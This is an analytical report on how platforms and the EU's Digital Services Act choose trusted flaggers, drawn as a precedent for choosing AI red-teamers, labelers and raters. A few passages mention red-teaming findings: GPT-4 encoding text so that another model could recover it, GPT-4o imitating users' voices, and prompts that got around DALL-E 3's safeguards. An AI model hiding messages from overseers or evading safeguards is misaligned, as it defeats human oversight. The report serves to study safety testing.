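# Trusted flagger programs as a precedent for choosing who supplies AI safety data

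## What flaggers, labelers and red-teamers supply

In a trusted flagger program, an online platform gives priority to reports of harmful or illegal content from selected outside organisations. These include child-protection hotlines, consumer associations, anti-piracy firms and government agencies. *On “Trusted” Flaggers* (Appelman and Leerssen, 2022) describes the usual privileges as faster processing of reports and access to special interfaces or contact points. Platforms set up the early programs voluntarily, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) now requires them to prioritise reports from organisations that national regulators designate.

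AI developers also draw on outsiders. Some try to provoke a model into harmful output before its release, while others compare its answers or sort examples into harmful and harmless. Platforms and developers make the final decisions about their own rules and products, but they base those decisions partly on what outsiders supply.

### One reported video

Google's *Transparency Report* describes a video in which a child's face appeared on another person's body, with audio implying that the child was gay. A member of YouTube's Priority Flagger program, which admits government agencies and non-governmental organisations, reported it as "hateful or abusive". YouTube found that the video broke its policies on harassment and cyberbullying, and removed the whole channel.

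Any logged-in user could have reported the same video. A user picks a reason from a list and can add comments or point to moments in the video. Priority Flaggers have their own web form, and YouTube reviews their reports ahead of others but applies the same rules. The reviewer checks the video against all the Community Guidelines, whatever reason the flagger chose, so a report of hateful content could end in a finding of harassment.

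If YouTube removes the video, the reviewer also records why. If the video breaks several rules, YouTube tells reviewers to enter the most severe violation. If several are severe, they enter the one that is most obvious or best indicates the uploader's intent. The uploader can appeal, and a person then reviews the case again.

The record of a case remains useful after the case closes. YouTube keeps hashes (digital fingerprints) of removed content to block new uploads of the same material, and where possible it files each copy under the original's removal reason. In an account of how it manages harmful content, YouTube says it also uses removed content "to train our machines for better coverage in the future". It reports that human reviews continuously supply most of its automated systems with data, amounting to millions of data points. In most cases those systems only pass a suspect video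 to a reviewer, but they act without one when their confidence is high.

More detailed records are more useful for training. In YouTube's earlier years, reviewers logged only the action they took, such as a strike or an age restriction, and many of those old removals are now categorized as "Other". These entries show that a video was removed, but not which rule it broke. The Trust & Safety Professional Association says in *Setting Up a Content Moderator for Success* that enforcement decisions may become training data and so need to be accurate down to the sub-policy.

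Nobody outside the company can tell whether this particular video was used for training. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed seven of the DSA's trusted flagger organisations and found it similarly unclear whether patterns in the organisations' reports feed back into platforms' algorithms.

### Who hands over what

A flag, which EU law calls a notice, is a report that a specific item may break a platform's rules or the law. Flaggers identify the item and say what they think is wrong with it, often with evidence. Under the DSA, senders have to explain why they think the content is illegal, give its location, identify themselves and include a statement of good faith.

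A label is a recorded judgment about an item, such as "violating" or "safe", that a company uses to decide a case or to train or test a model. In the case of the child's face, the Priority Flagger supplied the flag and YouTube's reviewer supplied the label. Outsiders sometimes supply labels directly. According to a *Wired* investigation relayed by Tubefilter (2018), YouTube paid small sums to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to analyze videos for its machine learning. Some questions called for subjective judgment, and the workers had little incentive to think hard about their answers.

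Engineers train a classifier, a model that assigns items to categories such as harmful or harmless, by showing it many labeled examples. It then sorts items that no person has judged.

A rater supplies scores for an AI system's outputs or preferences between them. YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations* describes third-party evaluators who give feedback on search results and recommended videos. YouTube uses this feedback to evaluate and train its search and recommendation systems. The evaluators work separately from the reviewers who enforce the Community Guidelines. Chatbot developers commonly ask raters which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict such preferences, and use its predictions to train the chatbot.

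A red-teamer is a person or organisation that tries to make an AI system fail or cause harm so that its developer can fix the weakness. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI commonly asks red-teamers to record the prompt and the model's output (or the whole conversation), the category of the problem, a level of risk on a fixed scale, and notes on how they chose that level. A red-teamer's submission therefore resembles both a flag and a label, since it points to a problem and grades it. OpenAI's staff still determine whether the output violates a policy.

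All these people and organisations are data suppliers: a company uses their flags, labels, ratings or test findings in its enforcement or safety work.

### Four routes into enforcement

A company can use what a supplier provides to direct reviewers' attention, give staff examples for interpreting a rule, train automated systems, or test those systems. It may use a single report for several of these purposes in turn.

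Large platforms have few reviewers for the number of posts they receive. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for the spring of 2023, which were 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. The order of review therefore matters, and YouTube prioritises flags from its Priority Flaggers because it acts on them more often than on flags from average users. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, automated flagging first detected 9,126,392 of the videos removed in one quarter, users 266,797 and organisations 63,797. Organisations thus accounted for under 1 percent of all removals, but nearly a fifth of those that people detected first.

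Red-teamers can similarly redirect a developer's attention. GPT-4's red-teamers found that it could encrypt and decrypt text in formats such as Base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain characters. OpenAI then put more work into evaluating whether one model could disguise a text and another could recover it.

Examples also determine what a written rule means in practice. When YouTube considers a new policy, its staff watch dozens or hundreds of videos and work out which ones each draft would remove. Outside experts help flag new concerns and understand local context. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, YouTube worked with experts to identify cases of people inciting hatred along ethnic and religious lines. An expert who explains why a phrase amounts to incitement in one video probably also influences how reviewers judge later ones.

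OpenAI's staff face a similar task at the end of a red-teaming campaign. They separate the findings that an existing policy covers from those that no policy covers. For the second group, they must either write a new policy or change what they want the model to do. Testers of GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI decided that the assistant should use only its preset voices, and used the red-teaming data to develop safeguards and a way to detect when it used any other voice.

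According to YouTube's *How machine learning and content reviewers enforce policies*, training on reviewers' inputs improves the decisions that automated systems make "on a much larger scale". Machine learning first detected 95 percent of the 9.3 million videos that YouTube removed in the last quarter of 2020. But only reviewed items produce these labels, which Lykouris and Weng call selective sampling. If nobody reports a type of content and no system flags it, reviewers never label it, and the next classifier has little to learn from. Lykouris and Weng propose sending some posts to reviewers mainly to get labels, even when the posts themselves would not justify the reviewers' time.

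The clearest parallel at AI developers is the reward model, which is trained on raters' preferences and then used to train another system. Red-teamers can also have some effect on training. Ahmad and colleagues write that testing early versions of a model, before OpenAI has added safeguards, might inform the first rounds of post-training, when a developer adjusts a model's responses after its initial training.

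Labels can also be used to test how well moderation works. YouTube's Violative View Rate estimates the share of views, excluding spam, that go to videos that break its rules. YouTube calculates it from reviewers' judgments of a sample of videos. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* calls this the primary metric for the company's responsibility work. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the rate fell from 0.63–0.72 percent in the last quarter of 2017 to 0.08–0.09 percent in the last quarter of 2024.

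Those ranges are confidence intervals, and YouTube acknowledges that they do not account for the quality of the raters who judge the sample. If those raters and the people whose decisions trained the classifier both mistake a harmful video for an acceptable one, the video would stay up and also count as clean in the measurement. The sample does not depend on flags, however, so it can turn up violating videos that flaggers and automated systems both missed.

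OpenAI used red-teamers' prompts to build automated tests for its image generator DALL-E 3. Open-ended testing had uncovered gaps involving misleading images, self-harm imagery and prompts that got around the safeguards against sexually explicit pictures. For selected areas, OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate more prompts from the testers' originals. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that writes DALL-E 3's image requests refused or sufficiently rewrote prompts that violated policy. A tester's choice of what to try can therefore remain part of an automated test after the red-teaming campaign ends.

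### Deciding and choosing what gets decided

Platforms formally decide what to do with the content flaggers report. According to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, platforms have "the sole responsibility to decide" on notices, and YouTube does not promise Priority Flaggers an easier standard for removal. Platforms do refuse some requests. Van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Article 22 Digital Services Act*, recounts that Facebook did not comply when the Dutch interior ministry flagged election disinformation, although the evidence covers only five requests. One organisation told Sekwenz and colleagues that platforms had thanked it for reporting content it was certain was illegal, then replied that the content did not violate their terms of service.

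Lykouris and Weng's model separates the choice of whether a post stays up from the choice of whether a person reviews it. Without a review, the software has only the post's type to go on. It keeps the post if posts of that type do no harm on average, and removes it otherwise. A reviewer can see how harmful the individual post is, and the model makes the optimistic assumption that reviewers get this right. Review therefore changes the outcome only for posts that differ from the average of their type, and somebody has to choose which posts to review.

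Suppose a type contains 1,000 posts, of which 50 are harmful, and the software leaves them all up. Reviewers have time to check 50 posts. If they choose posts at random, they will find two or three harmful ones. If a knowledgeable flagger sends them 50 posts of which 40 are harmful, they will remove all 40. The reviewers judge every post correctly in both cases, but they remove far more harmful posts with the flagger's help. Now suppose the flagger reports only abuse aimed at one group. Abuse aimed at other groups stays up, even though the reviewers have made no mistakes.

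In Lykouris and Weng's model, an algorithm picks the posts for review, whereas a trusted flagger does part of the picking from outside the platform. Reviewers still make the decision, but only if they examine what is flagged. Van de Kerkhof discusses the risk of "rubberstamping", in which a platform restricts whatever a trusted source reports without examining it in depth, so that the flagger effectively makes the decision.

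At OpenAI, according to Ahmad and colleagues, internal teams generally set the first priorities for testing because they know the model and have seen the early results. Outside experts then narrow or widen the list. The priorities for GPT-4 included the natural sciences and cybersecurity, while those for DALL-E 3 focused more on misleading images and bias. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of case studies by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, concludes that a team's composition introduces biases and can shape the results. Even a developer that weighs every finding fairly can miss a danger that none of its testers thought to look for.

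A supplier can shape outcomes without having the power to decide them, which matters for how companies choose suppliers. YouTube looks for Priority Flaggers with expertise in at least one policy area who report often and accurately. One measure of accuracy is the action rate, the share of a supplier's reports that the platform acts on. It depends on the platform's own judgment, so a platform that accepts reports without careful review will record a high rate. Precision, the share of reports that are correct by an independent standard, avoids this problem. Recall, the share of all violating items that the supplier finds, accounts for what the supplier misses, which the other two measures do not. If a platform holds 10,000 violating videos and an organisation reports 200 of them with no false reports, its precision is perfect but its recall is 2 percent, and all 200 videos may be in the same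 language.

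## How organisations become trusted flaggers

YouTube chooses its own Priority Flaggers, whereas national regulators choose trusted flaggers under the DSA, even if platforms would have chosen others. YouTube and the regulators both look for expertise and accurate reporting, but they rely on different evidence and exclude different groups.

### YouTube's program

YouTube launched its program in 2012 under the name Trusted Flagger. It worked with government agencies and NGOs from the start, and also with individual volunteers. According to Tubefilter's *Shifting Focus Within YouTube's 'Trusted Flagger' Program Has Angered Some Participants*, organisations applied through their contacts at YouTube, while individuals needed an invitation. YouTube invited people who had flagged many videos with high accuracy. Members could report many videos at once, see what YouTube decided and get faster reviews.

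This produced a small group of volunteers who reported very large numbers of videos. One of them, who goes by LightCode Gaming and joined in 2016, knew of roughly 12 individual flaggers and said they had reported 9.5 million videos in four years. By the same account, 200 NGOs reported 157,437 videos in that time and 70 government agencies reported 700. The averages are about 790,000 videos per volunteer, 790 per NGO and ten per agency.

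LightCode Gaming was unhappy with YouTube when it gave these figures, and they count all reports, whether or not they were correct. The volunteers look less important in YouTube's own figures. In the second quarter of 2021, individual trusted flaggers first detected 0.86 percent of the videos that YouTube removed, and most of those were spam. Automated systems first detected 94.4 percent.

YouTube ended individual membership of its Trusted Flagger program on 27 May 2022. Volunteers had been complaining for some time. LightCode Gaming said that team meetings stopped in 2018 and that YouTube later took months to review some reports. A YouTube spokesperson told Tubefilter that automated flagging had improved (*YouTube is axing all individual volunteers from its Trusted Flagger program*). The company now wanted organisations with "deep knowledge in fields like misinformation and hate speech".

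YouTube was now selecting for specialist knowledge rather than volume. A volunteer could qualify by spotting many obvious violations, which software could now do too. An NGO that reports 200 videos a year adds almost nothing to the total number of reports, but it may recognise a coded slur that both the software and a general reviewer would miss.

An NGO or agency that wants to join YouTube's program today asks its local contact at YouTube or Google. Admission is by invitation, and Google's criteria include expertise in a policy area, the capacity to submit requests, and objectivity in flagging. Before joining, participants must attend a training on the Community Guidelines and how YouTube enforces them. All members are subject to a non-disclosure agreement, and YouTube reserves the right to remove any who do not participate significantly.

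YouTube may review some applicants more closely, including organisations from countries with a history of human rights abuses or suppression of speech. This could keep out a government agency that wants to silence critics. But the rule covers any organisation from these countries, so a human rights group may face the same extra review as the government it criticises.

The published criteria set no minimum accuracy rate and include no promise of reasons or an appeal for rejected organisations. YouTube can refuse participation at its sole discretion.

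Google uses different criteria where it expects reports in bulk. Its Trusted Copyright Removal Program lets copyright owners submit thousands of notifications a day, and Google looks for owners with a record of sending high-quality notices in consistently high volume. Volume still matters in copyright enforcement, where a rights holder may be trying to remove thousands of copies of one film.

Many other platforms have similar arrangements. The European Commission's *Study supporting the implementation of the trusted flaggers mechanism* (2026) surveyed them through interviews and desk research. It identified 47 voluntary schemes, according to Radel-Cormann's *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (2026). Platforms ran 31, civil society organisations 12 and governmental organisations four. The schemes most often covered intellectual property, cyber violence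 and the protection of minors, and cyber violence against women.

The study found that the schemes often selected flaggers by reputation. Reputation is easy to check, and a hotline with decades of experience has probably earned it. A new group, or one that works in a language nobody at the platform reads, may be just as accurate but have no reputation there.

### The three conditions in Article 22(2)

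Under the DSA, an organisation applies for trusted flagger status to the Digital Services Coordinator of the EU member state where it is established. The Coordinator is the national regulator that awards, suspends and revokes the status. The applicant must show that it meets all three conditions in Article 22(2).

An organisation must have particular expertise and competence in detecting, identifying and notifying illegal content. The DSA leaves the definition of illegal content to national law and other EU law, so an organisation could know YouTube's hate speech policy well and still be unsure whether a post is a crime in Austria. In Tech Policy Press' *Building Trust in the Digital Service Act's Trusted Flaggers*, van de Kerkhof points out that trusted flaggers had until then mostly reported violations of platforms' terms of service.

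The applicant must also be independent from any provider of online platforms. This condition does not mention governments, political parties or paying clients.

Finally, it must carry out its flagging work "diligently, accurately and objectively". Most of the argument about commercial and political interests is about what "objectively" requires, because the independence condition covers only ties to platforms.

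Recital 61, part of the DSA's explanatory preamble, restricts the status to entities, so individuals cannot apply. Its examples of entities that might qualify include police units that refer terrorist content to platforms, hotlines for reporting child sexual abuse material, and organisations that report illegal racist expression. It also encourages industry associations to apply in order to represent their members' interests.

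### From application to priority

Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's regulator, asks applicants for their founding documents and for evidence that they meet each condition (*Article 22 Trusted Flaggers Guidance Document*, 2024).

To show expertise, applicants describe how they appoint the people who will do the flagging and what experience those people have. They can add published reports on their earlier work. To show independence, they submit audited accounts, agreements with funders, conflict-of-interest rules and details of directors' other interests. A director also swears that the funding comes with no conditions that would affect the organisation's decisions. A new organisation can submit budgets and financing plans for two years instead of past accounts.

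As evidence of diligence, accuracy and objectivity, the regulator asks for written procedures for finding and reporting illegal content, and policies for corrections and complaints. If the applicant has already flagged content for platforms, the regulator also asks for reports or letters of recommendation from them.

Coimisiún na Meán aims to decide within three to four months of receiving a complete application. It can do its own research, and it gives reasons for approving or refusing an application. YouTube does not promise to tell applicants why they were rejected. However, Coimisiún na Meán requires much more paperwork than YouTube, and the status brings no money. The interview study by Sekwenz and colleagues takes its title from a complaint about the lack of pay.

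Waiting times vary widely between countries. Some regulators have granted trusted flagger status to several organisations within months, while others have large backlogs and publish no timetable, according to eco's *Position Paper on the Commission Draft Guidelines on the trusted flagger mechanism* (2026). eco is a German association of internet companies that also runs a hotline for illegal content.

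A successful applicant receives the status for one or more areas of expertise. A subgroup of Coordinators drew up an indicative list of areas, which ranges from copyright and phishing to wildlife smuggling and incitement to suicide. Platforms have to prioritise an organisation's reports only within the areas for which it has the status. The Central Bank of Ireland, for example, has the status for financial fraud and scams, so platforms would not have to prioritise its report of a video that incited violence against migrants.

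The status is valid across the EU and applies to every platform within the scope of Article 22, wherever the platform is established. When Lithuania's regulator admits an anti-piracy firm, a platform based in Ireland has to prioritise that firm's notices, and neither the platform nor the Irish regulator has a say in the decision. One country's lenient assessment can therefore affect platforms and users everywhere in the EU.

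The Coordinator then tells the European Commission about the award, and the Commission publishes the flagger's name in a public database. BVDW (2026), Germany's association for the digital economy, complains that it is unclear whether priority starts with the award or with the database entry. The Commission does not have to alert platforms to new entries, so a platform might not know that it must give an organisation's notices priority.

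The length of the status also varies. Coimisiún na Meán's *Trusted flaggers* page lists the Central Bank's status as lasting three years, to April 2028. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), which works on freedom of expression and privacy, criticises the scheme for awarding the status indefinitely. It wants government-affiliated flaggers to reapply every two years, because an organisation's funding or leadership may change after it is admitted.

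### The draft guidelines

Finland's regulator made the first award on the Commission's list in March 2024, to an anti-piracy organisation. Coordinators had no common guidance at the time. That May, Jahangir, Vialle and Moses wrote in *More Questions Than Flags* (2024) that many people were still wondering how the mechanism was taking shape, particularly for civil society groups that might apply.

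In March 2025, a Commission official told Brandstätter (2025) that guidelines should be ready by the end of that year. The Commission published a draft on 29 May 2026, along with its study of voluntary schemes, and took comments until 10 July. It planned to adopt the guidelines in the second half of 2026 (European Commission, *Targeted consultation*, 2026). Jahangir (2026) reported in *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* that they were still a draft on 18 November.

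The draft includes a common application form and advises Coordinators not to ask for more evidence than they need. It also lets them review applications out of order to favour areas of expertise with few flaggers. Otherwise, a Coordinator with a queue of anti-piracy firms would have to assess those firms before reaching an applicant with expertise in self-harm.

The draft allows applicants some links with platforms. Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations, quotes a passage stating that financial support from a platform is "not, in itself, incompatible" with independence. Cooperating with a platform to submit notices does not disqualify an applicant either. The applicant must still reach its decisions neutrally and objectively.

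A stricter rule would have excluded some of the most experienced candidates. Many hotlines in INHOPE, an international network that deals with child sexual abuse material, already had partnerships with online services, which recognised them as trusted flaggers or reporters. eco argues that automatically excluding hotlines because platforms contribute to their costs would harm the fight against illegal content.

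BVDW wants regulators to ask whether the nature, scope and conditions of the funding could impair the applicant's judgment. This test is sensible but hard to apply. Regulators can see from a funding contract whether a platform attached conditions, but not whether a hotline is lenient with its largest donor for fear of losing the next grant.

Euroconsumers would go further and have regulators ask about funding and cooperation only when there are concrete signs of a problem. But a regulator that does not routinely ask is less likely to find such signs. Euroconsumers also has a stake in the outcome, because it describes partnerships with companies, including platforms, as part of how consumer organisations work.

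Under the draft, Coordinators should verify not only that applicants are independent from platforms, but also that they have "a sufficiently high degree of impartiality" and are free from political or other influence that could undermine their objectivity. *Joint submission from Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and ARTICLE 19* (2026) welcomes this passage, while GNI objects that the draft does not explain what the test means in practice. For example, an anti-racism group that campaigns for stricter hate speech laws has a political aim but may still judge individual posts accurately. The draft leaves each Coordinator to decide whether such a group is impartial enough. It is more specific about public authorities, advising against giving trusted flagger status to those that can order platforms to remove content.

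Private companies and owners of intellectual property can qualify too. But according to *Private companies can become 'trusted flaggers,' EU digital law draft guidance says* (Brandstätter, 2026), regulators should scrutinise commercial applicants more closely if they have no public interest mission and their private interests could reasonably affect their flagging. For instance, a Coordinator may compare the accuracy of such an applicant's notices with that of others in the same field.

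Industry groups object to treating commercial applicants differently. BVDW points out that Article 22(2) does not distinguish between public, non-profit and commercial applicants, and it wants regulators to judge all of them by the quality of their notices. eco adds that commercial flaggers have good reasons to be accurate. A firm that reports phishing sites for banks, for example, would lose clients and credibility if it kept reporting legitimate sites.

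eco's argument is plausible as far as false reports go. It does not address what the firm chooses to look for. A firm that works for three banks will search for sites that imitate those three banks, and every one of its reports may be correct while customers of other banks get no help. eco does accept that regulators could pay particular attention to whether applicants disclose whose interests they represent. Publishing that information with the award would at least let others see which interests have a flagger and which have none.

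The guidelines will not be binding even when the Commission adopts them, and the Court of Justice of the EU makes the final decision on what Article 22 means. BVDW still expects regulators and auditors to treat the guidelines as a benchmark. Coordinators had designated more than 70 trusted flaggers by the time the draft guidelines appeared.

### Who has the status

By 6 November 2026, Coordinators had designated 90 trusted flaggers in 22 of the 27 member states. According to Jahangir, they include child protection hotlines, anti-discrimination groups, fact-checkers, consumer organisations, copyright holders and private anti-piracy firms. A few are public bodies, including financial supervisors in Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Portugal, but none is a law enforcement body or an EU agency.

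In April 2026, the European Commission's list of trusted flaggers had 71 entries, of which Italy, Austria and France accounted for 26. Many organisations cover several areas. Scams and fraud appeared in 25 entries, while intellectual property and the protection of minors appeared in 23 each. Only five organisations covered elections and civic discourse, four covered incitement to self-harm, and one, the French branch of an animal protection fund, covered animal welfare.

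Intellectual property and the protection of minors were also among the most common subjects of the voluntary schemes. These fields already had organisations with staff, procedures and years of notices to show a regulator, so even a legal scheme that anyone can apply to will mostly attract organisations that are ready to apply. Euroconsumers complains that consumer organisations are only marginally represented, despite their experience with scams and unsafe products.

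Most of the broad areas on the Coordinators' indicative list had at least one flagger in April. One exception was illegal access to platforms or content, which includes failures to comply with geographical or language requirements. But a flagger listed under a broad area may not have expertise in everything it includes. Eleven flaggers were listed under "risk for public security", which includes terrorist content, and the list does not show how many of them know anything about terrorism. One of the eleven was a French association for the prevention of alcohol problems and addiction, presumably because the Coordinators put public health in that category.

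In April, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Poland and Spain had no trusted flaggers. Spain and Poland are among the EU's five most populous countries. In November, five member states had none, so at least one of the six must have gained a flagger by then.

Other countries had flaggers for only some harms. Estonia's three flaggers all covered intellectual property, and none covered child protection or illegal speech. Sweden had one flagger for child protection and one for scams and fraud. Ireland's only flagger was its central bank. Latvia and Malta also had no flagger for illegal speech.

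In principle, an organisation in another country can fill such a gap, because its status is valid throughout the EU. This works well for pirated films, since a firm in Vilnius can recognise one as easily on a Spanish channel as on a Lithuanian one. Hate speech is harder and requires the flagger to understand the language, recognise allusions and know the law that applies. In April, no designated organisation was based in a country where Polish, Czech, Bulgarian, Croatian or Spanish is the main language. Flaggers elsewhere may cover these languages, but the Commission's list does not record the languages in which flaggers work, so neither the public nor a regulator choosing which application to take next can use it to check.

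### Accuracy as an entry test

YouTube has an advantage over a Coordinator in choosing flaggers, because it can see how often an applicant has reported content, how many of those reports led to a removal and how many it rejected. A Coordinator depends largely on documents and on what it can find out for itself.

YouTube's records, however, show the action rate, which reflects how often the applicant agrees with YouTube. Suppose two organisations each report 100 videos, and independent experts would uphold 90 reports from each. The first organisation reports open slurs, and YouTube acts on 88. The second reports coded insults in a minority language, which YouTube's reviewers do not recognise, and YouTube acts on 45. The two are equally precise, but an entry test based on past action rates would admit the first and might well reject the second, which could teach YouTube's reviewers more.

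Applicants can also adapt to such a test, since their best chance of an invitation is to report only clear violations. If they join, YouTube's training will bring their judgment even closer to that of the reviewers. Some of this is useful, because flaggers who do not understand the rules waste reviewers' time. But it also makes flaggers less likely to disagree with reviewers, and such disagreements are how a platform might discover that it is misreading a rule.

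Having a regulator choose trusted flaggers does not entirely solve the problem. Coimisiún na Meán asks experienced applicants for platforms' reports or letters of recommendation, and a platform is unlikely to recommend an organisation whose reports it keeps rejecting. The draft guidelines' comparison of accuracy rates could have the same flaw if Coordinators calculated the rates from platforms' decisions.

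A regulator can avoid this by having a lawyer or another specialist check a sample of the applicant's past notices without seeing what the platforms decided. That would measure precision to the extent that the specialist can judge it. For flaggers that reapply, GNI suggests a cheaper measure, the share of their notices that are precise and substantiated enough to meet the draft's standards. This measure doesn't depend on whether the platform agreed, but a thoroughly documented notice can still be wrong about the law.

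None of these measures shows what an applicant fails to report. A regulator can address this only by comparing applicants with its existing flaggers, so being able to take applications out of order may matter more than another test of accuracy.

The two models also select for different expertise. Priority Flaggers report violations of YouTube's policies, and the program is global. Trusted flaggers under the DSA get priority only for reports of illegal content, and only organisations based in the EU can apply. A group in Myanmar that understands local incitement could become a Priority Flagger but not a trusted flagger. A European group that specialises in harassment could become a trusted flagger, but that status would not give it priority when reporting a cruel video that breaks YouTube's rules but no law. Google lets organisations belong to both schemes but requires them to send each kind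 of report through the right channel.

EFF and ARTICLE 19 fear that platforms will neglect their voluntary partners now that the law requires them to prioritise reports from designated trusted flaggers. They want the guidelines to recommend that the DSA scheme complement the voluntary programs, so that civil society groups without the status, and groups from outside the EU, are not sidelined. The draft guidelines allow platforms to open the trusted flaggers' reporting channels to other partners, as long as this does not hinder that priority, but do not require them to. A small group that is unknown to platforms and cannot produce audited accounts may therefore be unable to get either trusted flagger status or a voluntary partnership.

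## What platforms do with trusted flaggers' notices

Trusted flaggers are entitled to early decisions on their notices, but platforms can still reject the notices. Article 22(1) of the DSA, as Radel-Cormann summarises it, requires platforms to take technical and organisational measures to prioritise these notices and decide on them "without undue delay". The law sets no deadline in hours or days. YouTube makes a similar promise to its Priority Flaggers.

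### From submission to reply

A platform has to recognise who sent a notice before it can prioritise it. Many platforms make this difficult, according to the *Transparency Report 2025* by e-Enfance, a French child protection association that runs a helpline for young people. In November 2024, e-Enfance became France's first trusted flagger.

It sorts platforms' intake channels into six levels. Meta, TikTok, Discord and eBay are at the top, with dedicated portals that identify the sender as a trusted flagger and track each notice. Google and Snapchat have a dedicated form or email address, but the flagger cannot track its notices. X and Reddit use a general form that mentions trusted flaggers. Temu and Twitch use general forms that don't mention them, so a trusted flagger's notice may end up among ordinary users' reports. Sites such as Doxbin, where e-Enfance found no working way to report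 anything, are at the bottom.

When a platform recognises that a notice comes from a trusted flagger, it moves the notice up the queue. Suppose 5,000 reports are waiting and reviewers check 1,000 a day. A new ordinary report will wait five days, while a trusted one could get a decision today. Each trusted notice also pushes the ordinary reports back by one place. A few dozen such notices would hardly delay them, but tens of thousands would.

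The reviewer should apply the same test to both reports, and Google's *View our partner programs* confirms that this also holds for Priority Flaggers.

Unlike Priority Flaggers' reports, legal notices do not always get a human review. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) counts 741,820 notices of illegal content on YouTube between January and June 2025, more than half of them about copyright. YouTube processed 30 percent of all these notices without human involvement. Google does not say whether any of those came from trusted flaggers.

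Google's reviewers check a legal notice against the company's policies before they consider the law. If the content breaks a policy, Google may remove it worldwide, but if it only breaks a law, Google usually blocks it just in the country where it is illegal. A notice can therefore succeed on grounds that the flagger never raised, and those grounds determine who can still see the content. e-Enfance objects to platforms blocking content only in France, because an intimate image of a French teenager may then remain visible everywhere else.

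The platform should then tell the flagger what it decided. e-Enfance received responses to 96 percent of its notices to YouTube and to all of its notices to X. But Snapchat and Roblox sometimes said only that they had taken appropriate measures, so the helpline could not tell victims whether the content was gone. Removals are not always final. One organisation told Sekwenz and colleagues that platforms had repeatedly taken down and then restored some large pages it had reported.

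### Organisations' share of YouTube's removals

Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* breaks down removed videos by who or what detected them first. Organisations first detected 63,797 of the videos removed from October to December 2024, according to Kashmir Reader's *India leads global list of YouTube takedowns* (2025). Google's figures for the previous quarter are very similar.

| First detected by | July–September 2024 | October–December 2024 |
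|---|---|---|
| Automated flagging | 8,830,498 | 9,126,392 |
| Users | 225,347 | 266,797 |
| Organisations | 60,336 | 63,797 |
| Government agencies | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9,116,182 | 9,456,987 |
| Organisations' share of all removals | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Organisations' share of those people detected first | 21% | 19% |

Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* defines the "organisations" as NGOs in the Priority Flagger program. Google's *Transparency Center* gives a newer total of more than 20.7 million removed videos for the second half of 2025, but does not break it down by source.

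Organisations' share of all removals understates their role, because YouTube's systems scan videos as users upload them. In the last quarter of 2024, 55 percent of the removed videos had no views, so no outside organisation had a chance to find them. Even among the roughly 4.3 million removed videos that somebody had watched, organisations first detected at most 1.5 percent.

The table also leaves out some of what organisations achieve. It counts only the first detection of each video, so an expert's report about a video that software has already flagged does not count. It omits the 54 million videos that YouTube removed that quarter because it had terminated their channels, even though a single flag can cause a termination, as the one about the video with the child's face did. YouTube also excludes removals for copyright, privacy and other legal reasons.

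Trusted flaggers under the DSA sent YouTube very few notices. In the first half of 2025, Google counted 22 from them among the 741,820 notices YouTube received, or about one in 34,000. Ten of the 22 concerned hate and harassment, a category in which YouTube received 8,319 notices. One trusted flagger, e-Enfance, reports sending YouTube 52 notices in all of 2025. If both counted in the same way, e-Enfance sent at least 30 of them in the second half of the year.

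Trusted flaggers sent YouTube so few notices in early 2025 that priority under Article 22 cannot have changed much there. Priority also could not have saved much time in a typical case, because YouTube's median time to act on any legal notice was under a day. It would mainly help with notices that take much longer.

### What flaggers achieved in 2025

Some trusted flaggers report that platforms removed almost everything they flagged. Point de Contact, a French hotline for illegal content, sent 29,640 notifications in 2025, and 28,800 of them (97 percent) led to removals, according to Better Internet for Kids, an EU-backed portal on child safety. The removal rate for child protection content was 99.88 percent. INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026) gives a rate of only 64 percent for non-consensual intimate images.

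The overall removal rate is so much higher than the rate for intimate images that these images could have made up at most about 8 percent of the notifications, even if platforms removed everything else. They are also harder to judge, because a reviewer can often recognise child sexual abuse from the image itself but cannot tell from a picture of an adult whether that person agreed to its publication.

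Point de Contact published these figures as a trusted flagger, but its report also covers hosting services, which do not have to prioritise trusted notices. The 97 percent therefore probably includes some notices that were not entitled to priority.

Debunk.org's *2025 Yearly Report of Trusted Flagger Work* covers only trusted notices. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian NGO that investigates disinformation and online scams, sent Meta 1,468 reports covering 26,255 Facebook pages between April and December 2025. Meta acted on 1,465 of the reports, or 99.8 percent. Debunk.org searched Meta's public ad library for pages that broke Meta's own Community Standards, particularly through fraud, so Meta could accept the reports without deciding any difficult legal question.

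Meta's speed was much less consistent. It took 75.4 hours on average to decide, and the weekly averages ranged from 7.4 hours to 332.8 hours, or almost two weeks. Debunk.org reported one scheme in which fraudsters posed as Interpol and Europol and offered refunds to people who had already lost money to scams. Individual ads often ran for only 6 to 15 hours. At Meta's average speed, many would have finished before Meta decided, although removing the page would still prevent later ads.

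e-Enfance made 4,150 removal requests in 2025, but sent only 1,946 of them as a trusted flagger. Most of the rest concerned private messaging services, which are outside the DSA's scope. More than half of its trusted notices went to TikTok, which removed 845 of the 1,021 items. Instagram, Snapchat, X and YouTube together removed 311 of 670, or 46 percent. If TikTok's figures are included, the rate for the five platforms rises to 68 percent. A flagger's overall rate can thus depend heavily on which platform it reports to most.

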